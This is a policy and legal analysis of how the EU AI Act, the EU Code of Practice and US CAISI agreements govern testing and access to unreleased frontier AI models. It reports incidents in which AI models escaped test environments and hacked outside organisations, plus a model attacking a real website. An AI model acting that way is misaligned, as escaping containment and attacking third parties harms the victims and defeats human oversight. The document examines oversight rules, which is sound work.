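Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU kept this exemption when it amended the Act in July 2026. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. It would cover a small model that researchers train only to study how deception arises, but not a model that the company also plans to sell.

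Article 2(8) is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. The definition doesn't mention the general public, so supplying a model to a few European companies would probably count. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, which can include the developer's own use. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* confirms that the exemption covers work on commercial products as well as pure science. However, it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

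The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exclusion is the biggest obstacle to early access, because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate only general-purpose AI models. If an unreleased model falls outside the definition, the Commission can't order access to it, however dangerous it is.

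Article 55, however, suggests that the powers do reach unreleased models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's "development", which they can hardly do if they start only when development is over. According to the law firm Freshfields, Recitals 114 and 115 of the Act require developers to assess risks and ensure cybersecurity throughout a model's life cycle.

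### When a model's life cycle begins

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret these rules, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. If the same developer trains the model further, before or after release, it is still the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

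Suppose a company releases a model in March and by September is testing a version with extra training in computer use. Under the guidelines, the September version is part of a model already on the market, so the company can't easily claim that it is only a research model. If the company had started a new pre-training run instead, the result would be a new model, and the exemption could apply again.

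The Commission may know about a new model long before its release, but that doesn't give it a right to test the model. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches, or is expected to reach, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training, the threshold above which the duties for systemic risk apply.

Guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A developer could therefore argue that the life cycle only determines which risks it must have assessed by the time it releases a model, and that the European Commission has no authority over the model until then. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives this argument some support, since it lists research, development and prototyping before release among the Act's exemptions.

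### The breaches of summer 2026

Two sets of incidents were the first real test of these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later, on 2 August. The developers' duties had already applied for a year, but the developers might argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events before that date. That argument wouldn't apply to a failure that continued afterwards, such as test environments that were still insecure.

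#### When the Commission sent its first requests

The first information requests went out in August, though some news reports date them to October. On 26 August, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two separate sets of requests from the Commission. The requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, while those about safety and security went only to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission didn't name these developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

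In its safety requests, the Commission asked developers what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. It also asked how they monitor models after release and protect them against theft by people or other AI systems. The answers don't give any evaluator access, but a developer that exaggerates the access it grants now risks a fine for misleading the Commission.

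The October date comes from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Euronews' report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Stanciuc also dates the requests about the breaches to October. The Commission therefore probably sent general requests in August and specific ones to the two companies in October.

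It's less certain that the October requests asked about external evaluation. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She didn't name any companies, and the topics match those of the August requests, so she may have meant the August requests. On 9 October, she had told the scientific panel that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

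#### Possible proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. The answer could matter because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level.

By 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings against the two companies and no evaluation under Article 92. Its spokesperson mentioned only requests for information, so the Commission had apparently not ordered access in these cases either, but it would not have to announce such an order.

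The Commission had considered using this power even before it took effect. When Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once enforcement began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By then, OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model without an order. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos.

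### Does the Act cover the breaches?

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that both sets of breaches happened during testing. This argument is strong if the models were new and unreleased, because Article 2(8) would exempt the tests and, under Article 3(63), the models wouldn't yet be general-purpose AI models. The companies would have had no duties under the Act for those models, although other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.

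The exemption in Article 2(8) covers a test only if the model was not yet on the market or in service. If Anthropic was already selling the Claude model that attacked the three organisations, the exemption doesn't apply. The Commission therefore needs to know which versions escaped, when Anthropic released them, and whether they came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions is of limited use to the Commission. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit this definition well. Deliberately letting an agent work on the live internet comes closer only if the other conditions are met.

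Bloomberg's sources said the Act could also apply by treating the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument works best if the escaped version belongs to a model already on the market, because Article 55 then clearly applies. An agent hacking another company during a test is good evidence that the developer underestimated what the agent could do or overestimated how well the test environment would contain it.

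If the escaped model was completely new, the breach is only indirect evidence about the released models. If the same team had tested the escaped model and a released one in the same kind of environment, the Commission could reasonably suspect that the team had also assessed the released model poorly, and ask for the records. But it would still have to show a failure concerning the released model before it could fine the developer.

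The case for exemption is stronger for a new model that nobody uses yet. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) support it, while the Commission would have to rely mainly on the reference to development in Article 55, on recitals and on its own guidelines. But the exemption might only delay scrutiny, because once the developer releases the model, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks of development, and the Commission can request its earlier test results.

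### Models that only employees use

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can apply to models in internal use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which wants evaluators to have more access to models inside companies, but the paper examines the counterarguments in detail.

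According to this argument, a model usually needs tools and permissions to do useful work, such as writing code or running experiments, and these make it part of an AI system. Under the Act, a developer can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this view, a coding agent that OpenAI gave to employees in an EU office could bring the model behind it under the Act, even if OpenAI never sold it.

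Pistillo also points out that the opposite view would have an odd result, because the Act could then apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most powerful general-purpose model.

The main objection also comes from Recital 97, which says that the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose internal agents write much of the code for its products would struggle to meet these conditions. The objection is weaker for the most capable models, because the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

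Location is a more serious problem. If only employees in California use a model, it's doubtful that the developer has put it into service in the EU. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that this could include research results sent to European staff. That reading would go well beyond the ordinary meaning of placing a model on the market, and no EU court has decided the question.

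A developer might also claim the exemption for scientific research if it uses the model for AI research. Pistillo compares the Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific experiments from research to develop products. By analogy, a model built to study deception in a controlled setting would be exempt, but one used to help train the company's next commercial model would not. The comparison is imperfect because some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law has a broad concept of scientific research that includes privately funded work.

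Even Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts work on a model before its first internal use. The argument would therefore apply to the summer breaches only if employees were already using the escaped models for other work.

### What an access order could include

An access order's scope depends on which interpretation the courts accept:

| What the Commission wants to test | If the exemption covers all work before release | If the Act covers new versions and internal use |
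|---|---|---|
| A model on the EU market | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run | No | Yes, as part of the same model |
| An unreleased model that employees in the EU use for work | No | Probably |
| A completely new model that nobody uses yet | No | Probably not, because of Article 3(63) |

The second row could help evaluators who need a helpful-only version of a released model. If all versions from one pre-training run are the same model, a developer can't refuse access to the helpful-only version merely because that version is unreleased. The Commission would still have to show that its evaluation required that version.

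The Commission cannot use an order for one model to gain access to another. Regulation 2026/1755 requires developers to give access to all the necessary elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the Commission ordered access to a Claude model on sale, it could try to reproduce the summer's attacks with that model, but it could not demand the weights of an unrelated successor just because Anthropic kept both on the same servers.

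The regulation's rule on interim measures doesn't settle the matter either. The rule refers to making a model available, which in EU product law includes every later supply as well as the first. Keeping a model off the market could therefore mean stopping further supply of a model that has already been released. In any case, an implementing regulation can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

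For a completely new model, the Commission may therefore have to wait until release to order access. It could prepare by asking the developer for voluntary access or by discussing the planned tests in a structured dialogue. But if the developer refused, customers could be using the model before the Commission's experts had tested it.

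## External evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

Many of the largest developers have made promises to outside evaluators by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models before release, and to give evaluators free access to those models afterwards.

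### What signing the Code means

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), the Code's official page, it is a voluntary tool developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act.

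The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Many of the Code's smaller signatories therefore probably have no obligations to external evaluators at present. The experts also warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

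Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory can't treat it as a complete defence. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code as such. A signatory that skipped external testing would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with Article 55, and would have to convince the AI Office that it had assessed the risks properly by other means.

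By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters of the Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same duties towards evaluators as the others. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

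#### What a developer must show if it doesn't sign

Article 55 applies to Meta and OpenAI alike, whether or not they sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance through appropriate methods other than the Code. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, lists three: gap analyses (which compare a company's practice with what the rules require), independent evaluations, and extensive documentation. ALLAI expects developers who use these methods to face more scrutiny and paperwork, while signatories will probably face fewer audits.

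A non-signatory may therefore hire external evaluators to produce evidence, but it decides how much access they get. It also hasn't promised not to retaliate against them if they publish unfavorable findings.

How much freedom non-signatories have in practice depends on the AI Office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes what the office asked developers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler concludes that the office expects a developer either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If the office applies this expectation strictly, a non-signatory that uses no external evaluators will have to explain what it does instead.

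### Testing before release

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must carry out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must run its own tests of the model, and Appendix 3.5 requires it to have independent external evaluators test the model too.

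This duty can continue after a model is released. A signatory must reassess the model if something undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or the model gaining access to new tools. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, it can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid, so it won't necessarily need the evaluators again every six months. Developers don't have to involve outsiders in the quick tests they run during training.

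#### Who counts as independent

Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" person or organisation as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect this freedom.

The definition doesn't settle whether an evaluator that accepts a fee is financially dependent. A small company that earns most of its income from a single developer can't afford to lose that client, unlike an evaluator with twenty clients. A strict reading would disqualify any evaluator the developer pays, leaving mainly government institutes and organisations with other funding.

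Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security. If they see commercial secrets, they also need a confidentiality agreement. As evidence of expertise, the Code accepts a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, three years of relevant work or equivalent experience.

The AI Office is trying to turn these criteria into scores. Before the Code was finished, *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission's network might produce a shortlist of qualified reviewers for both companies and the Commission. In July 2026, the office presented a scoring system for qualification and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose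 AI models*, which the office published in October, the experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office describes the result as its current view, which may change.

These scores will not decide whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop expressly excluded that question. An evaluator might therefore be independent enough to work for OpenAI under the Code but not to test its models for the Commission, or vice versa.

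#### What the evaluators must receive

External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support as the developer's internal testers:

- **Access:** as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one.
- **Information:** as appropriate, the system prompt, a description of how the model should behave, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
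- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as suitable for most risks and methods.
- **Resources:** enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores.

This goes well beyond the black-box access of AL1 and includes much of AL3. The weak point is the phrase "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents the listed items, such as activations and gradients, as examples of adequate access. The Code's glossary supports a stricter reading. It defines "including", which introduces the list, as marking the minimum required, and "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

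Under the stricter reading, an evaluator who needs gradients to search for a hidden trigger should get them. But the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary. If it decides that prompts are enough, the Code gives the evaluator no appeal procedure. The developer may also consider that deeper access makes theft easier, and it must run background checks on contractors who could reach the weights of an unreleased model.

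The 20 days are only an example. An evaluator whose tests are ready may need less time, while a study that compares how well novices perform laboratory tasks with and without the model could take much longer. A developer that offers five days hasn't automatically broken the Code, but it should be able to explain why five days were enough for that test.

The rule on logs is stricter. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. The Commission's own evaluations have this protection only if the Commission orders the developer to disable its logs. Developers can still watch for theft by recording who connected, when, and how much data left the server, because these are not inputs or outputs. They can also ask the evaluator for permission to log more.

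The appendix has no rule on what evaluators may publish about a test before release. The developer must pass any available reports to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators must keep control over publishing their findings. Whether they can tell the public anything depends mainly on the contract.

#### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory doesn't need external evaluators for a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". For example, a developer sells model A, which external evaluators tested in March, and wants to release a cheaper model B in September. Model B doesn't need new external tests if A qualifies as a safe reference model and B is similarly safe or safer.

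The developer must first show that A is a safe reference model. A must have already been on the market when the Code was published, or the developer must have completed a full assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The developer must also know A well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think A's risks are unacceptable.

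Model B must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which B could cause harm. B must not score higher than A on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference between the models, such as a new ability or weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. With invented scores, it might look like this:

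| Risk | Benchmark score of A | Benchmark score of B | Does B need external evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 60% | 58% | No, if B also meets the other two conditions |
| Cyberattacks | 41% | 52% | Yes |

If B can control laboratory robots and A can't, B probably needs an external test for biological weapons as well. B scores lower on the benchmark, but the robots create a new way to cause harm.

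The exception makes sense for small updates. Without it, scarce evaluators would spend their time retesting nearly identical models. But the developer runs the comparison itself, and it may disregard minor increases in ability if it thinks they don't materially increase the risk.

Once the developer has assessed B and sent its report to the AI Office, B can become the reference model for C, and C for D. If each model scores one or two points more than the last, D could be clearly more capable than A although no outsider has tested any model since A. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, but it doesn't limit the length of such a chain or require the developer to compare new models with the last one that outsiders tested.

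A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers discover that A is much better at hacking than anyone thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for B or to fulfil all the duties it had skipped. In the meantime, the developer may have to reassess B anyway, because the discovery casts doubt on the reasons for considering B safe.

#### When the developer can't find an evaluator

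The other exception applies if a signatory searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A developer starting from scratch would therefore need at least 40 business days (eight weeks) to run a 20-day call for evaluators and a 20-day test, plus time to choose an evaluator and negotiate a contract. This delay is a good reason to have standing agreements with several evaluators.

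The exception doesn't specify what the developer must offer. If a developer advertises three days of access with no payment and a ban on publication, perhaps nobody will apply. That would hardly count as a serious search, but the AI Office would have to find out the terms. The developer must at least justify the lack of an external evaluator in its Model Report, the document on the model's risks that it sends to the office. Public scores for evaluators would make it easier to check a claim that none was qualified.

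### How the duty changed during drafting

The first draft of the Code was shorter and vaguer. It required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. It listed the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers, and testing could include a review of the developer's own evidence. The quoted sub-measure didn't define "sufficient" or set any testing time.

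The Decoder also pointed out that the AI Act itself does not provide for such external tests. This is the best legal argument for making them optional, because a code that helps companies comply with a law shouldn't add new duties. The AI Office answers that external evaluators are a key part of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to do. This argument is reasonable if a developer's own tests are unreliable without an outside check, but it doesn't prove that every model needs one.

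The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was the basis for the last round of drafting. Critics objected to its emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. They wanted developers to be free to use other forms of outside help, such as contributions to internal tests, rewards for reporting flaws, and flaw disclosure policies. They also argued that fixed criteria for evaluators could exclude useful methods and people, because there was not yet an agreed way to judge an evaluator's quality.

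The point about quality was fair, as the AI Office was still working on its scoring system more than a year later. The other proposals are weaker substitutes for an independent test. An expert who contributes to a company's internal test generally works within the company's choices about which version to test and for how long, while an independent evaluator can find out that those choices were wrong.

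The main argument for external testing by default is that developers who expect a bad result have an incentive to avoid testing, and a default would make them justify skipping it. If testing is optional, they can skip it without giving a reason, and the AI Office can't tell whether they were hiding something or saving time.

The final text makes external testing the default, with two exceptions. It no longer names the AI Office as a tester, and it keeps white-box access only "as appropriate". It also adds a definition of independence, a ban on storing test runs, and a benchmark of 20 business days for testing.

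### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, as part of monitoring its risks. The evaluators are entitled to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question,
- that version's chains of thought, if available, and
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought if available.

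Developers can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting people download the weights. They don't have to provide access to a model that is similarly safe or safer with regard to the same risk.

Free access matters in practice because a single long test of hacking skills can use 100 million tokens. Ordinary customers often can't buy access to the chains of thought or the version with the fewest safeguards. Still, the list is shorter than the one for tests before release. It doesn't mention a minimum testing time, activations or gradients, so an academic who studies a model's internals can't rely on this measure.

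Developers must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. For the model version with the fewest safeguards, they may use stricter criteria and security measures and admit fewer people, which is sensible because that version is the most useful to criminals. But the Code sets no deadline for answering an application, no minimum number of evaluators and no procedure for challenging a rejection. A developer could publish fair criteria and then admit only three researchers, and the AI Office would have to decide whether three is "adequate".

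The rules on logs are looser after a model's release than before it. Developers may store and analyse the evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They may not train their models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

#### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators because of their tests or publications. In practice, this should rule out a lawsuit or a blocked account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

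1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly permitted it.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't intentionally do anything with the model that could seriously endanger the public.
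4. They don't use their findings to threaten the developer, users or other companies. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects evaluators who make honest mistakes. An accident like the configuration error at Irregular, which let a model attack a real website, would not in itself break the third condition, but an evaluator who deliberately let a model attack a hospital's network could not rely on the promise.

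Under the fifth condition, a developer's disclosure procedure may not delay or block publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, after the developer learns of them. If an evaluator reports a way around a model's safeguards, the developer normally has that long to fix it before publication.

The Code allows a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A developer could invoke this for the findings that matter most, such as a reliable method for getting instructions for a biological weapon from a model. There are good reasons to keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the flaw, but they are less convincing as reasons to hide that the flaw exists. The Code doesn't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute.

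The promise also covers only legal and technical retaliation, so a developer could stop inviting a critical evaluator back without breaking it. For an organisation whose work depends on repeated access, this may be a more realistic threat than being sued or blocked.

#### Who benefits from the promise

Two professors who find the same weakness in a model may have different protection under the Code, depending on how they got access. The developer has promised not to retaliate against a professor who applied under Measure 3.5 and is testing a version with few safeguards. If the other professor uses an ordinary paid account, and the terms of service forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, the developer can probably close that account without breaking the Code.

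The more natural reading of the promise is that it covers only people whom the developer has admitted. It refers to "the" independent external evaluators, follows directly after the rules on selecting them, and has a condition about how they use "their access". The second professor can still argue for a broader reading, because someone with no ties to the developer fits the Code's definition of "independent external", and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

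| Person | Access under the Code | Protection by the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator admitted under Measure 3.5 | Yes | Yes, under the five conditions |
| Company hired only for tests before release | Yes, under Appendix 3.5 | Unclear; its contract matters more |
| Academic or journalist with an ordinary account | No | Probably not |
| Expert appointed by the Commission | No, but the Commission can order access under Article 92 | Probably not |
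| The developer's own employee | No | No |

The Code has a separate, weaker provision for employees. It lists, as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture", a policy of not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Even an admitted evaluator may have trouble enforcing the promise, because the evaluator has not signed the Code. The evaluator can report a blocked account to the AI Office, which may treat it as evidence that the developer isn't monitoring its model properly. It is uncertain whether a national court would accept the promise as a defence if the developer sued. Proposed safe harbours would also protect researchers whom no company has selected.

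### What developers do in practice

The best evidence about compliance is in the Model Reports, and most of it isn't public. A signatory must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave its internal testers and external evaluators, or have the evaluators send the information about their own access directly. The office can then check whether the external evaluators got less than the internal testers. The report must also explain why the signatory chose the evaluator and how the evaluator's input affected the decision to release the model.

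The office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report covers how external evaluators influenced the decision, but not what access they had. The office might therefore learn only three weeks after release that an evaluator had just two days with the model.

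The developer has to publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards in general terms, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to include how long the evaluators had or what they requested but didn't receive.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose that they made these choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The criticism goes a little too far for signatories, who must keep a record of their "key decisions" in assessing risks and show it to the AI Office on request, but it does apply to what people outside the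 Office can see.

#### Comparing the companies

Outsiders have to rely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed eight companies, and one recent model from each, against Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not, so a poor result for them would show that they do less than the Code requires, but not that they have broken a commitment.

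Published testing times suggest that even signatories often gave evaluators less than the Code's 20 business days. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, and Apollo Research, AISI and SecureBio had less time with later models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these tests took place before the Commission could enforce the Act. The short testing times don't prove a breach, because 20 days is only an example and these evaluators may have brought tests they had already developed. But four short tests at two leading developers make it unlikely that 20 days was normal practice.

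Some evaluators have had deeper access than before. For example, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber classifiers, and METR had employee-like access at Anthropic. But neither developer has to give the next evaluator the same access.

#### OpenAI's framework

Signatories must also describe in a general framework how they manage systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) published its version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law on frontier AI. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new level of risk, it considers additional evidence such as red teaming by human experts and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". This is compatible with the Code if OpenAI obtains an external evaluation for every model that doesn't qualify for an exception.

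The framework's approach to harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code requires both internal and external evaluations before release. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and thinks many of the dangers, such as influence operations, are better addressed by monitoring after release than by evaluations before it. OpenAI may be right that a laboratory test can't predict how a propaganda campaign will affect millions of people, but if no outsider tests its model for manipulation, the company should be able to point to one of the exceptions.

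OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) connects the company's support for the Code with its network of outside red teamers and its work with CAISI and AISI. Both institutes are government bodies and should easily meet the Code's test of independence. Members of the red teaming network would qualify only if they, too, are financially independent of OpenAI and free to reach their own conclusions.

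It is less clear how developers are applying Measure 3.5. A programme that gives researchers free use of the public model would fulfil only part of it, because evaluators should also have access to chains of thought and to a version with fewer safeguards. Outsiders can most easily check whether a signatory has published its selection criteria. Perhaps only the signatory and the AI Office know how many applicants have been admitted, and to which versions.

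#### What the AI Office may ask for next

The office began checking in August 2026, when it sent its first information requests to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered the access these developers give external evaluators. The office is also considering whether evaluators should work inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on such "embedded" evaluations. Participants will discuss whether evaluators should have access to internal models, training data and incident records, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

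The Code doesn't mention embedded evaluators, but the workshop could still affect what it requires. Signatories have promised that their evaluations will be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If the AI Office concludes that embedded evaluation is now the state of the art for some risks, such as a model that evades control inside the company that built it, it could ask signatories why they don't use it. A developer could reply that signatories promised only "adequate" access, with 20 days as an example, and that hosting a permanent team of outsiders is a different kind of commitment that would have to be added to the Code.

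## US government testing agreements and the laws proposed to replace them

Congress has passed no law like Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, so the US government tests new models by agreement with the companies that build them. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, negotiates these agreements with one developer at a time. Three states have their own laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Three proposals in Congress would make outside testing compulsory.

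### What a CAISI agreement contains

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST described them at the time as memoranda of understanding, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. Such memoranda usually record what two sides plan to do without creating duties a court would enforce.

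CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The main public description of them is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a short announcement that doesn't include the text of any agreement. It leaves many of an evaluator's practical questions open:

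| Question | What the announcement discloses |
|---|---|
| When can CAISI test a model? | Before its public release and afterwards |
| Which versions does it get? | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards |
| Who takes part? | CAISI, and evaluators from across the government |
| Can the tests involve secret material? | Yes, the agreements support testing in classified environments |
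| How deep does the access go? | Nothing about activations, gradients or weights |
| How long does a test last? | Nothing |
| What may CAISI publish? | Nothing |
| What if a developer withholds a model? | Nothing |

The word "frequently" implies that some tests don't include a version with weaker safeguards. Without knowing which ones, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result reflects the model's abilities or only its refusals.

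Developers can use CAISI's findings to make what NIST calls "voluntary" improvements to their products. The government learns from the findings what the models can do and how American AI compares with that of other countries. Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements therefore serve intelligence and industrial policy as well as safety, which may explain why the government wants access even to models it has no power to stop.

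### What CAISI has tested and what it has published

By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't name the models or give separate figures for tests before and after release, so the number of pre-release tests may be well below 40.

CAISI published some of its early results, including joint reports with the UK institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had started asking about this in August. The public therefore can't use CAISI's recent work to check developers' claims about their own models.

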